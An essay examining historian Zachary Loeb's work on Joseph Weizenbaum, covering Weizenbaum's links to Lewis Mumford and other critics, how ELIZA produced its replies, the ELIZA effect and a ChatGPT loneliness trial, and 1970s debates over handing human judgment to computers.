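# Zachary Loeb on Joseph Weizenbaum, ELIZA and today's chatbots

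## Who Loeb and Weizenbaum are, and why Loeb places Weizenbaum among other critics

Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008) was a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations with people and that many now call the first chatbot. He spent much of the rest of his life warning about computers, most famously in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Zachary Loeb, a historian of technology at Purdue University, has written about Weizenbaum since at least 2015. Loeb cares most about two of Weizenbaum's warnings, that people credit programs with understanding they do not have and that people let computers make decisions that require human judgment. Since the arrival of ChatGPT, Loeb has used both warnings to criticize AI hype, meaning public claims about AI that go beyond the evidence for them.

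### Loeb's career and his writings on Weizenbaum

Loeb came to Weizenbaum through his work on disasters. In a radio interview, KSJD's *Y2K* (2024), he described his subject as "the end of the world", or more exactly the idea that humanity's romance with science and technology must end in catastrophe. His doctoral dissertation at the University of Pennsylvania, *Approaching Midnight* (Loeb, 2023), was about Y2K, the date problem that many people in the late 1990s feared would make computers fail when the year 2000 arrived. The problem arose because mid-century programmers had shortened dates to save expensive computer memory. Loeb rejected the view that Y2K was a panic about nothing, and stressed how much repair work had gone into preventing a calamity. He argued that the episode exposed how heavily society relied on complex computer systems and how fragile those systems were.

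Purdue University's *History Directory* lists Loeb as an assistant professor who works on computing, cybersecurity, technology and disasters. According to his Purdue profile, he is writing a book on Y2K and is interested in past critics of technology, such as Weizenbaum and the American writer Lewis Mumford. He also writes a blog, LibrarianShipwreck, which is older than his academic career. *Luddites revisited* (2014) quotes a post from it that compares modern technology firms to the factory owners whom the Luddites fought.

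Loeb has written about Weizenbaum in a book introduction, a journal article and two blog essays. He wrote the introduction to *Islands in the Cyberstream* in 2015. The book is a long interview with Weizenbaum that first came out in German in 2006, according to the bookseller Travelin' Storyseller. The first blog essay, "An island of reason in the cyberstream", covers Weizenbaum's life and thought. It was probably out by July 2021, when Loeb discussed Weizenbaum and Mumford on *Tech Criticism Before the Techlash*, an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us. The episode notes mention a piece of his that fits the essay's description. The journal article, *The Lamp and the Lighthouse* (Loeb, 2021), appeared in *Interdisciplinary Science Reviews*. The second blog essay, "Computers enable fantasies", came later and explains why Weizenbaum's warnings still apply. Roughly Daily's *On the one hand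 the computer makes it possible in principle* (2023) had recommended it by 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release.

### Weizenbaum's career

Weizenbaum came from a Jewish family in Berlin that fled Nazi Germany for the United States in the mid-1930s, when he was about twelve. According to the MIT News obituary *Joseph Weizenbaum, professor emeritus of computer science, 85*, he worked on analog computers in the early 1950s, helped design and build a digital computer at Wayne University in Detroit, and in 1955 joined the General Electric team behind the first computer system dedicated to banking. He joined MIT as a visiting associate professor in 1963 and received tenure within four years. He is known technically for SLIP, a list-processing system, and ELIZA, a program he published in 1966 that answered typed sentences by matching keywords and rearranging the user's words. He taught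 at MIT until he retired in 1988, moved back to Berlin in 1996 and died in March 2008.

In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum explains how computers work and attacks the culture around them at elite universities, whose leading AI researchers he mocks as the "artificial intelligentsia". He wanted computer professionals to take responsibility for what they built, and to ask whether a machine ought to do a task before asking whether it could.

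Loeb thinks Weizenbaum was worried about computers before he saw users take ELIZA seriously and open their hearts to it. That experience is the usual explanation for why he became a critic, and the obituary gives it too. Loeb accepts that it sharpened Weizenbaum's criticism, but at a RAND Corporation symposium in 1965, Weizenbaum was already calling computers "potentially dangerous instruments" and urging his colleagues to learn to say "I will not do this". He also predicted that computer people would one day need a doomsday clock like the atomic scientists' one. Loeb therefore looks for the rest of the explanation in what Weizenbaum read and whom he knew.

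### The case for a community of critics

Loeb argues that Weizenbaum belonged to a community of social critics who treated science and technology as proper targets for criticism, and that his warnings are hard to understand apart from that community. He was responding in 2021 to the picture of Weizenbaum as a lone Jeremiah, the biblical prophet whom nobody heeds. Many other portraits also show Weizenbaum as isolated. Longreads' *A Certain Danger Lurks There* (2023), for instance, makes the milder claim that he was "a lonely figure among computer scientists" for the last three decades of his life.

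Some of the evidence is in the opening pages of Weizenbaum's 1976 book, where he names writers who had voiced "grave concern" about the unchecked advance of science and technology: Mumford, the political theorist Hannah Arendt, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, the historian Theodore Roszak, Alex Comfort and Kenneth Boulding. He also draws on Max Horkheimer and Erich Fromm. These writers disagreed about plenty, but Loeb finds a common complaint in their work, that societies sacrifice human needs to the technical systems and technical thinking they are attached to.

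Several of these people were, like Weizenbaum, Jews who had fled the Nazis. Weizenbaum often refers to the Holocaust, and in 1976 he wrote that civilisation was as imperilled as it had been then. Loeb points out that a number of Jewish thinkers after the war, including Arendt, Fromm, Günther Anders and Hans Jonas, also connected the Holocaust to a distrust of new technology in general. Weizenbaum's comparison was common among them, though it can sound like an exaggeration about software when read alone.

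Weizenbaum's connection to Mumford is better evidence than a list of names, since any author can claim distinguished predecessors. Mumford read the entire manuscript, and Weizenbaum thanks him in the book as "that grand old man". Weizenbaum also credits Mumford with persuading him that it can matter when a member of the scientific establishment says what "humanists have been shouting for ages".

### Mumford's myth of the machine

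Mumford (1895–1990) wrote about cities, architecture, literature and technology. Penn Libraries, which holds his papers, counts him among the foremost American intellectuals of the twentieth century. He had been hopeful about machines in the 1930s, but the Second World War, in which his son died, and the atomic bomb ended that hope.

Mumford used the phrase "the myth of the machine" for the mistaken belief that science and technology will solve every human problem. He set out the idea in two volumes, published in 1967 and 1970. The "machine" consists largely of people. Mumford's earliest examples were the labour forces that built the pyramids, masses of workers drilled into standard, replaceable parts under a single command. He called such a structure a megamachine. Its modern form joins government, the military, business and science, with the computer at the centre. In his 2018 essay *From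 Megatechnic Bribe to Megatechnic Blackmail*, Loeb distinguishes two claims within the myth, that the megamachine is "absolutely irresistible" and that, provided nobody opposes it, it is "ultimately beneficial".

Mumford thought people believe the second claim, even while being turned into parts, because they take a bribe. The system offers them a share in its products, and in return they stop asking for anything it does not offer. In *The Magnificent Bribe*, published in Real Life, Loeb repeats Mumford's 1970 list of these products, which includes refrigerators, private cars, telephones, washing machines and the computer. Mumford saw value in them. He rode in cars and flew on planes himself, and he warned against rejecting the products out of hand. A bribe only works if people want what is on offer. But it bothered him that people gave up their ability to choose in return. "Once one opts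 for the system no further choice remains", he wrote in 1964.

Loeb adds a stage he calls blackmail. The bribe draws people in, and once they have seen the drawbacks, fear of exclusion keeps them there. His example is Facebook. When everybody uses it, a person gains little by joining and loses a lot by leaving. Mumford died before Facebook existed, so this extension is Loeb's and has to be judged on its own merits.

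Mumford thought the megamachine drew its power from people's belief in it, and he described scientists as its new priesthood. A dissenting scientist was therefore more valuable to him than another dissenting man of letters, which helps to explain the advice he gave Weizenbaum. Weizenbaum (1972) also drew on the myth in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, arguing that technological metaphors had so pervaded people's thinking that "we have finally abdicated to technology the very duty to formulate questions". Loeb thinks this deepened Mumford's argument, and that seems right. Mumford had worried that people would look to technology for every answer, and Weizenbaum added that it had begun to determine which questions they could ask.

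### The letters, and the quarrel with Kranzberg

Loeb's main archival source is Weizenbaum's letters to Mumford. He quotes letters dated from August 1972 to January 1984, and in the early ones Weizenbaum mostly reports his progress on the book. In November 1973 Weizenbaum wrote that he was as frightened of the task as a layman asked to perform surgery. In August 1974, as President Nixon was resigning, he worried that Americans would now think their troubles were over. A month later he described his work as carrying "a lamp into a dark fortress", and that November he compared himself to a lost sailor and Mumford's thought to a lighthouse he had come to rely on. Loeb took his title from the lamp and the lighthouse.

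Loeb acknowledges that Mumford's letters to Weizenbaum are lost, and that a historian cannot always recover phone calls and visits either. He therefore uses Weizenbaum's surviving letters as evidence about Weizenbaum and takes Mumford's views from Mumford's published work. This is a sensible approach that supports most of what he wants to show, but it gives less support to his remark that Mumford found a "kindred spirit" in Weizenbaum. The remark is probably true, since Mumford read a long manuscript by a computer scientist when he was nearly eighty, and Weizenbaum thanks him for encouragement. But we can't tell from the letters whether Mumford learned anything from Weizenbaum or merely approved of him.

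They reveal more about a clash in the spring of 1976. At a Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology conference called "Technology at the Turning Point", Weizenbaum gave a talk against technological inevitability, the belief that a technology will come whatever anyone decides. Another speaker, the prominent historian of technology Melvin Kranzberg, "railed against the enemies of technology" and named Mumford "most emphatically" among them. Kranzberg had already written of "intellectual Luddites" in 1964, and in a 1967 review he had called Mumford a "prophet of doom" and wondered whether something had gone wrong with technology or just with the prophet.

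Weizenbaum gave Mumford his objections to Kranzberg in a letter of 6 April. He thought that calling critics enemies of technology was a way to avoid answering them. Kranzberg had also accused Mumford of technological determinism, roughly the view that technology drives society and people merely follow, although Mumford had spent his life looking for alternative kinds of technology. Weizenbaum also pointed out what he called a "very neat trick", by which Kranzberg attributed every benefit to the essence of technology and every harm to human weakness.

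This is Weizenbaum's account, written to Mumford, who had been attacked, and Kranzberg might have told it differently. That hardly matters for Loeb's purposes, because the letter shows Weizenbaum treating the attack as one on a position he and Mumford shared, as we would expect from a member of a community rather than a lone critic.

### How far the thesis holds

Ellul and Roszak, both on Weizenbaum's 1976 list, later cited him in their own books, and the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman drew on him in 1989 to warn that computers could dehumanise. Citations in both directions are better evidence of a connection than Weizenbaum's list alone, though they prove only that these people read one another, not that they were in touch. Evidence from outside Loeb's article suggests wider contacts. The advisory group for *Modern Technology* (1980), an issue of the journal *Daedalus* on whether technology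 was a problem or an opportunity, included both Weizenbaum and Langdon Winner, another well-known critic. The group also included the business historian Alfred Chandler and the economist Albert Hirschman, so Weizenbaum's membership at least shows that he took part in the general debate about technology.

The evidence best supports a shared body of thought and one close friendship. Loeb has shown less evidence of a "community" in the sense of people in regular contact.

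Loeb places Weizenbaum among other critics, but Weizenbaum plainly felt alone. By March 1978 he was telling Mumford that the world seemed to be getting "exponentially worse" while his own efforts could grow "only linearly". In 1984 he asked which holes in the dam a man with ten fingers should try to plug. He had some reason to feel outnumbered. When the volume *The Computer Age* reprinted one of his articles in 1979, the editors followed it with two replies that disagreed with it. They did this for no other chapter.

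Loeb says in the article's abstract that Weizenbaum found the critic's role lonely, and he treats this loneliness as one more thing Weizenbaum had in common with Mumford. Mumford had often felt lonely as a critic too, and liked to compare himself to Jonah, the prophet who keeps saying what nobody wants to hear. On Loeb's reading, Weizenbaum first asked Mumford how to be a public intellectual and later how to be at peace with being ignored. It wore Weizenbaum down that the warnings changed so little, and having other critics for company did not help. These letters may exaggerate how unhappy he was, since people often save their gloom for a sympathetic friend. Loeb finds plenty of glum passages in Weizenbaum's public writing too, but few as mournful as the letter of March 1978.

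None of the eight thinkers Weizenbaum named in 1976 was a computer scientist. In March of that year he told Mumford that many colleagues in his own field had thanked him for the book and said they shared his concerns, but "have not uttered them publicly". The Longreads description and Loeb's thesis can therefore both be true, since Weizenbaum had allies among the humanists and silent sympathisers among the engineers. Mumford had wanted him to speak as a member of the scientific establishment, where the fewest people were willing to support him openly.

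## Why people credit a program with understanding

Weizenbaum's first warning began with ELIZA, and the program's simplicity gives the warning much of its force. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) described the program in enough detail for others to copy it, intending to make it less impressive. Once somebody explains a program in plain language, he wrote, "its magic crumbles away", and the observer moves it from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios.

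### How ELIZA answered

A user typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to a shared computer at MIT and got a typed reply. ELIZA took its rules for replying from a separate set of data called a script. The best-known script, DOCTOR, made ELIZA answer like a psychotherapist who turns a patient's statements into questions.

The program read the sentence from left to right and looked up each word in a small dictionary of keywords. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried by 1966 held about fifty. "I know everybody laughed at me" contains two keywords, "I" and "everybody", and a script could rank "everybody" higher, so that the reply was "Who in particular are you thinking of". Weizenbaum had noticed that people who say "everybody" usually have somebody specific in mind, but the program stored only the word's rank, as a number.

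Each keyword came with patterns for cutting up a sentence, and each pattern came with templates for building a reply. One of Weizenbaum's own examples is "It seems that you hate me". The pattern is:

(0 YOU 0 ME)

Here 0 stands for any number of words. The pattern cuts the sentence into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The template is:

(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)

The 3 stands for the third part of the sentence, so the reply is "What makes you think I hate you". The program drops "It seems that" and copies "hate" without using its meaning. If the user had typed a nonsense word instead of "hate", this rule would have copied that too. Weizenbaum compared the procedure to that of a foreigner who catches only "you" and "me" but wants to seem interested.

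If the user typed "It seems that you hate", the pattern would fail because the sentence has no "me". The program would then try other patterns, ending with one that fit any sentence containing "you". The program also cycled through each pattern's templates, so a user who kept saying similar things would not keep getting the same reply.

When a sentence contained no keyword, ELIZA could reply with a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or "I see". It could also use a small memory Weizenbaum had given it, which stored reworked copies of certain earlier sentences containing the word "my". In the paper's sample conversation, the user says early on that her boyfriend made her come here. Much later she types the single word "Bullies". The program finds no keyword, so it retrieves the old sentence and asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. The reply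 looks like the insight of a therapist who has been connecting what she has said.

Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, said that only this last reply had any real link to what came earlier in the conversation. Every other reply was based only on the line just before it, and readers who found the conversation smooth had supplied the continuity themselves.

ELIZA's role as a therapist did a great deal to make it seem to understand. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes there is some purpose in asking, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum chose the role for that reason. The program had almost no information about the world, and in most other conversations that would soon have been obvious.

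Retellings of the ELIZA story often leave out that users also had instructions. Before their first conversation with DOCTOR, they were told to imagine a problem, pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist and never step out of that role. Weizenbaum found it remarkable how quickly the replies got worse when a user broke the last rule. Suchman (2026), in *Why Computers Still Can't Chat*, argues that people in conversation work together to make themselves understood, drawing on a world they share. ELIZA's users had to do that work alone, and they had agreed to do it when they accepted the instructions.

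### The warning as an argument

Weizenbaum and Loeb mostly convey the warning through stories, but it can be set out in steps:

1. ELIZA understood nothing of what people typed.
2. People who knew this treated it as a confidant anyway.
3. Explaining the program did not break the spell, although Weizenbaum had expected that it would.
4. So a user's sense of being understood is no evidence that a program understands.

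It is safe to say that ELIZA, running the DOCTOR script, did not understand its users. Weizenbaum thought the test of understanding was whether a listener could draw valid conclusions from what it heard, and ELIZA discarded almost everything it received. He described hiding this lack of understanding as one of the program's main objectives.

In 1967, at least, Weizenbaum thought programs could understand some things. He argued that no person fully understands another either, and that "understanding" has to mean understanding well enough for some purpose. By that standard, he thought some later ELIZA scripts had succeeded. One of them could calculate areas, and when a user asked for the area of a ball, it first checked whether to treat the ball as a circle or a sphere. The argument is therefore about what counts as evidence of understanding, and it leaves open whether some other program understands.

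The usual evidence for the second premise is a story about Weizenbaum's secretary. According to the 1967 paper, she had watched him work on the program for a long time and asked to try it. "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine", he wrote. After a few sentences she turned to him and asked him to leave the room. Loeb notes that Weizenbaum often retold this story, and in later versions she reacted as though he had interrupted a private conversation.

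The story about the secretary proves less than people often take from it. Plenty of people would not want their boss reading over their shoulder while they typed about their troubles, whatever they thought of the machine. People also want privacy for their diaries, though nobody thinks a diary understands them. The secretary evidently took the exchange seriously enough to find it personal, but the story doesn't show whether she felt understood.

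The third premise is the weakest. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* reports that users stayed intimate with the program after Weizenbaum had explained how it worked. But in his 1967 version of the secretary story, Weizenbaum doesn't mention explaining the rules to her. Loeb also quotes Weizenbaum's 1976 book, where he wrote that the illusion was "most tenaciously clung to among people who knew little or nothing about computers". If so, knowing about computers did weaken the illusion, though not for everybody, roughly as he had predicted ten years earlier.

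The conclusion can hold without that premise. A single program that understands nothing but leaves people feeling understood shows that the feeling is not proof. Calling the feeling "no evidence" is a stronger claim, which would be true only if people felt understood as often by programs that understand nothing as by programs that understand something, and ELIZA can't establish this. Weizenbaum wrote that users would not defend the illusion "against all odds". They made excuses for odd replies until the excuses became too much, and then they changed their minds about the program. So someone who still feels understood after many hours on many subjects has slightly better grounds for crediting the program with understanding than someone who has typed five sentences as a pretend patient. The feeling is still a poor guide, particularly when a programmer has set out to produce it.

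### Loeb on the willingness to be fooled

Loeb's main addition is his argument, in *The Lamp and the Lighthouse*, that Weizenbaum was shocked less by ELIZA fooling its users than by "how willing those users were to be fooled". His evidence is a comparison with Weizenbaum's earlier paper, *How to make a computer appear intelligent* (1962), about a program that played the board game gomoku, or five-in-a-row.

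In 1962, Weizenbaum wrote that the author of an "artificially intelligent" program is setting out to fool some observers for some time. He proposed measuring the program's success by multiplying the percentage of observers fooled by the time they take to catch on. The game program created "a wonderful illusion of spontaneity", and he admitted that he had trouble beating it. But he expected observers to catch on eventually, feel "fooled a little", and call the program merely mechanical.

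Loeb writes that Weizenbaum built this program. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, points out that the paper credits R. C. Shepardson with writing it, and that Weizenbaum apparently designed the strategy. Loeb's slip is small and doesn't affect the comparison.

Loeb makes a good comparison when he says that tricking people about an opponent in a board game is different from tricking them about a therapist they trust. The two cases also differ on Weizenbaum's 1962 measure, which is how long people take to discover the trick. The secretary knew from the start that she was typing to a machine, so her score would be zero, yet Weizenbaum kept retelling her reaction. His 1962 theory did not account for a person who knows about the trick and carries on.

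"Willing" may not be the right word. Korducki quotes Weizenbaum's best-known sentence on the subject, from 1976, which says he had not realised that short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". People do not choose to be deluded, whereas being willing to be fooled is closer to a choice. Loeb's reading fits the contrast with the 1962 paper, but the word "delusional" suggests that Weizenbaum thought of users as victims at least some of the time.

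### What the term "ELIZA effect" covers

Later writers named all this the ELIZA effect, though they have not all defined it the same way. The technology blogger Gruber (2026) reproduces two definitions. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote in 1995 of people's tendency to "read far more understanding than is warranted" into words that computers string together. The sociologist Sherry Turkle described a tendency to "treat responsive computer programs as more intelligent than they really are". Hofstadter's definition is mainly about what people believe, while Turkle's is at least partly about how they behave. Loeb, by emphasizing willingness, also considers what people want.

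A person can believe that a program understands them, react as if it does, or want it to, without doing the other two. A man may believe that a program understands him and still find it tedious. The secretary reacted to DOCTOR as if it were a confidant, though she knew it was a machine. A lonely person may want a program to understand, know that it doesn't, and avoid thinking about that because the conversation is pleasant.

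The distinction matters because Weizenbaum hoped that explaining a program's rules would end the illusion that it understands. An explanation can correct a false belief, but it is less likely to stop a reaction that never depended on that belief, and it does nothing about loneliness. This may be why Weizenbaum's remarks seem inconsistent. He said that people who knew nothing about computers held on to the illusion most strongly, as one would expect if it were a false belief. But he also said that his secretary knew she was talking to a program and still wanted him to leave the room.

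Weizenbaum's 1966 paper also reports a different kind of case, in which some subjects were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. Someone who thinks a person is typing the replies can reasonably expect understanding, so these subjects are weak evidence of how people regard programs they know to be programs.

### How well the history holds up

The evidence for the original effect is mostly anecdotal. Weizenbaum didn't report how many subjects were hard to convince that ELIZA wasn't human, or how many people confided in DOCTOR. In the 1966 paper, he suggested making ELIZA worse in a controlled way to find the point at which people stop believing in it. He also asked what people come to think of a machine when they know it is one. Shrager describes an outline in Weizenbaum's archive, apparently for a companion paper, about how two people can each feel understood when only a fragment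 has got across. Weizenbaum never finished that paper or ran the experiments.

In the 1960s, researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital used ELIZA with a different script to study conversation, and reported that plausible exchanges often led to disputes about whether the computer was intelligent. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel was interested in how people made sense of a chatbot's replies and came to feel they had had an authentic conversation. His question was very close to Weizenbaum's, but he never published the research.

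The writer Ben Tarnoff argues that Weizenbaum recast ELIZA as a parody only later. But Loeb accepts Weizenbaum's account of it as a parody, quoting a 1995 interview in which Weizenbaum said the program "parodied" a psychotherapist and that it disturbed him when psychiatrists took the parody seriously.

The early papers support Tarnoff's reading. In 1966 Weizenbaum gave a practical reason for having the program play a therapist, which was that the role needs no knowledge of the world. In 1967 he told the secretary story as testimony to "the success with which the program maintains the illusion of understanding", and he sounds pleased with his program. His doubts in that paper about a colleague's plan to use such programs with real patients were technical. He did write that the program's aim must change from concealing misunderstanding to revealing it, but he presented this as the next programming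 task. Someone who read only the later interviews would think he was much more horrified at the time than these papers suggest.

But a change of tone doesn't mean that Weizenbaum invented the worry later. For this, Loeb relies on Weizenbaum's warnings at the 1965 RAND symposium. They came before the public reaction to ELIZA, since the ELIZA paper appeared in January 1966, but they may not have preceded the private reactions. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025), who studied the surviving code, date two versions of the program to 1965, and the 1966 paper already mentions subjects who were hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. Shrager thinks Weizenbaum had very likely seen people talk intimately to ELIZA before he published it. He could have seen this before the symposium as well.

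The symposium remarks are also about the responsibility of computer scientists in general, and barely address people feeling understood. Weizenbaum's two technical papers are better evidence on that point. The 1962 paper, which predates ELIZA, opens with an attack on AI as a way of fooling observers. In the 1966 paper, he warns that important decisions increasingly depend on computer output and that ELIZA shows how easily a program can create an illusion of understanding, and "hence perhaps of judgment". He adds, "A certain danger lurks there". So Loeb is right that the worry came early. Weizenbaum's horror at his own users seems to have come later, or at least he didn't publish it until later.

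Shrager goes further and claims that Weizenbaum never meant ELIZA to be a chatbot. He thinks it was a platform for research on how people interpret and misinterpret machines, and that DOCTOR was only a demonstration. He points to the paper's title, which calls ELIZA a program "For the Study of" communication between people and machines. In his view, the demonstration became famous by accident. Soon after the paper came out, the programmer Bernie Cosell wrote a version in Lisp that spread through universities over the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet. In 1977, just as home computers were arriving, a hobbyist magazine printed a short version in BASIC. Most people who have used "ELIZA" have used a descendant of one of these. The original code was lost until researchers found a printout in Weizenbaum's papers in 2021. Lane, Hay and colleagues got it running again on an emulation of the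 original machine (*ELIZA Reanimated*, 2025).

The archive supports much of this. Berry and colleagues, including Shrager, count at least five versions of ELIZA and describe scripts for teaching mathematics, discussing a poem and parodying Nixon. Later versions could hold several scripts at once, and teachers at MIT and Harvard used them. But the claim that ELIZA wasn't a chatbot goes too far. In *Inventing ELIZA*, a book Shrager also co-wrote, Ciston, Berry and colleagues (2026) say that Weizenbaum created a chatbot inside a larger environment for programming conversations. This is more believable, since Weizenbaum plainly put effort into making DOCTOR convincing and was pleased when it was.

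None of this weakens the warning much. Weizenbaum's intentions don't change how his secretary behaved. Shrager's account even strengthens the warning in one respect, because he argues that the illusion comes from the ordinary interpretation people do in every conversation. Weizenbaum's phrase about delusional thinking makes the illusion sound like a malfunction. If Shrager is right, people can't simply stop interpreting when the other party is a machine.

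### A trial with ChatGPT users

Researchers now have data that Weizenbaum lacked, though some of it concerns different things from those he described. In March 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, reported a four-week randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily, exchanging more than 300,000 messages. The researchers assigned each person to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

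People who used the chatbot more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less. The trial can't establish that heavy use caused this, because the researchers randomised the type of conversation but let participants choose how much to talk. Lonelier people may have chosen to talk more. Participants who trusted the chatbot more also tended to be more dependent on it.

Emotional dependence is a reaction, and probably involves some wishing too, since people come to depend on company they want. It doesn't measure whether they believed ChatGPT understood them. Trust is a closer measure, but people can trust a program's answers as they trust a calculator's. The trial therefore gives evidence from 981 people, rather than one, about the part of the ELIZA effect that the secretary illustrates, but it does little to answer Hofstadter's question about belief.

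## Which decisions should not be handed to computers

Weizenbaum's second warning is that someone who credits a program with understanding may go on to trust its decisions. *Computer Power and Human Reason*, subtitled *From Judgment to Calculation*, distinguishes calculation, which is following rules to a result, from judgment, which is choosing in the light of values and experience. A payroll program calculates. A judge setting a prison sentence also follows rules, but he must decide how much remorse should count, and he knows about remorse partly from having felt it. Weizenbaum rejected the idea that people could tell a computer everything a judge knows.

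Loeb says that for Weizenbaum the proper question was whether computers should do certain things, not whether they could. That is a fair summary, but Weizenbaum had two reasons for answering "no", and Loeb doesn't always distinguish between them.

### The arguments from ability and from principle

On page 227 of the book, Weizenbaum argues that because "we do not now have any ways of making computers wise", nobody should now give them tasks that demand wisdom. The word "now" is in both the premise and the conclusion, so the argument would no longer apply if somebody found a way to make computers wise.

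Some forty pages later, Weizenbaum argues from principle. "There are some human functions for which computers ought not to be substituted", he writes, including any that involve "interpersonal respect, understanding and love". His objection would hold even if a computer performed these functions perfectly. *The Potential Harms of AI Psychotherapy* (Ranisch and Meier, 2026) treats these passages as the core of his critique.

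Loeb's sentence about "could" and "should" fits the argument from principle. So does his quotation from a 1977 article, where Weizenbaum says that no humane therapy should rest on a power to deceive, which was the only power ELIZA had. But Loeb also explains that Weizenbaum blamed his colleagues for not asking whether it was appropriate to delegate a task, and he supports this with the sentence from page 227, which is about ability. He adds that Weizenbaum doubted a computer could ever be wise. That doubt has no time limit, but it is still about ability.

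In *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976), Weizenbaum pointed out that he had set no upper limit on a computer's intelligence. He argued that a computer learns about the world through experience unlike ours, so its intelligence must always be alien to some human affairs. He was still making this argument at Davos in 2008, two months before his death. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* describes him on a panel there, objecting to an artificial companion because "She was never a child" and "She has no history".

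More computing power wouldn't give a machine a childhood, so this version of the argument should last longer than the one on page 227. The Nobel Prize-winning geneticist Joshua Lederberg disliked much of the book, but in his review he agreed that compassion and judgment need "the life-long experience of having been human" (Lederberg, 1976). Today's large language models complicate the argument because they learn from the writing of millions of people who did have childhoods. It is an open question how much of a human life that writing can convey.

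The Stanford computer scientist Bruce Buchanan tried to reduce the whole book to a short argument. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, set it out roughly like this:

1. It is wrong to make people count as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they miss whatever people can't put into language.
3. So it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

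This version combines a moral premise with a premise about ability, so it would fail if a program did fully understand people. The argument from principle is supposed to hold even if such a program existed. Buchanan also doubted that the moral premise was as simple as it looks. When people vote, for example, we want the system to treat them as anonymous, and they don't feel dehumanised by this.

### Colby's computer therapist

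The original example was psychotherapy. In February 1966, a month after the ELIZA paper appeared, Colby, Watt and Gilbert (1966) announced a program that could "conduct psychotherapeutic dialogue" in *A computer method of psychotherapy*. Kenneth Colby was a Stanford psychiatrist who knew Weizenbaum. The three imagined a computer system handling several hundred patients an hour. In a passage quoted in *Can A.I. Treat Mental Illness* (2023), they thought the human therapist "would not be replaced" but would help design and run the system, and would no longer be limited to one patient at a time. The question for them was whether talking to the program could benefit people with mental disorders.

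Ranisch and Meier report that Weizenbaum had little doubt therapy programs were feasible, but he called using them "immoral". Colby called this "pseudo-moralizing". He argued that the need for treatment would always exceed the supply of therapists, so it was immoral to give up a technology that might help. More than thirty years later, Colby still held that a program need not understand its patients, so long as it could "deliver the requisite simulated conversational goods".

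Ranisch and Meier see a conflict between outcomes and principle, and think Weizenbaum would refuse a machine therapist even if patients got better. The book supports that reading, but his reply to McCarthy complicates it because his basic objection there was to an effect of machine therapy, the self-image it would give patients. He feared they would come to regard themselves as mere objects, which he thought would be "prohibitively costly" to human culture.

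That is a prediction about outcomes, though over a longer period and for more people than Colby had in mind. Researchers could at least partly check it by asking patients how they see themselves after months with a program. If their self-respect was intact, Weizenbaum would have to give up this reason or say that a machine therapist is wrong simply because it is a machine. He might answer that no questionnaire can detect a change in a whole culture's idea of a person. That may be true, but then it is hard to see how he could know the change was coming. In his reply, he also doesn't mention the patients Colby was worried about, who would otherwise see nobody.

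### Inevitability and the duty to say no

Loeb emphasizes responsibility, which matters whether or not computers are wise. He quotes Weizenbaum's remark that the myth of inevitability is "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience", because it relieves everyone who believes it of responsibility. An engineer who thinks somebody will build automated therapy sooner or later has little reason to ask whether he should build it. If enough engineers think this way, they will build it, and it will seem to have been inevitable.

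Loeb concludes that the present technological situation came from decisions, and that people could have decided differently and still can. In his introduction to *Islands in the Cyberstream*, which The New Republic quotes, he wrote that Weizenbaum "sought to reawaken the ethical imagination of his peers". Weizenbaum ended his book by asking those peers for the "simple kind of courage" it takes to say no.

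An engineer is responsible for his own work, even if somebody else would take the job he refused. Weizenbaum had a partial answer to the objection that such a refusal changes nothing. In a letter of March 1976 he told Mumford "how enormously powerful examples can be", though his later letters suggest that he became less sure of this.

Weizenbaum said he was asking others only to obey their own "inner voice", not to adopt his criteria. Buchanan's better objection was that we can't hear other people's inner voices, so "we do not necessarily feel safer" when they have consulted them. Weizenbaum's criteria weren't much help either. He wanted researchers to renounce projects with irreversible side effects that they could not entirely foresee, which Buchanan pointed out would cover almost any interesting work on energy, communication or transport.

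Weizenbaum had also asked why scientists who proposed halting some experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, should have to give a reason. Buchanan rightly thought they should, since the public and its representatives can't make informed decisions otherwise. A scientist who refuses without giving reasons asks everyone else to defer to an expert, but Weizenbaum didn't believe people needed experts to answer moral questions for them.

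Weizenbaum worried about the people who use programs as well as those who build them. Programs are often so complex that nobody understands the basis for their decisions, and managers and physicians who rely on them then stop feeling responsible for the results. Buchanan drew a practical test from this concern. A competent manager understands why the program made its decision, and remains able and willing to override it.

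### What McCarthy objected to

Weizenbaum's targets included John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. Loeb reports, from the same letter of March 1976, that McCarthy disliked the book but could fault only its style, which he accused Weizenbaum of learning from Mumford. Weizenbaum was delighted. McCarthy may have said nothing more on that occasion, but his review, "An Unreasonable Book" (1976), criticised much more than the style, and Weizenbaum was answering it by the middle of April.

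McCarthy agreed that computers shouldn't do what nobody should do. But he couldn't see what was wrong with machine psychotherapy if it cured people, apart from objections that he put down to "new left" politics. He challenged Weizenbaum to show him a way to knowledge besides science. Weizenbaum's maxim was that people with a firm sense of themselves "do not need to ask what they should do". McCarthy found this "menacing", because he thought it would take a priesthood to apply it to a particular case. In a shorter review the following January, he added that once such applications become concrete, people should discuss them in terms of costs and benefits, not "obscenity". Weizenbaum had called connecting computers to animal brains "obscene".

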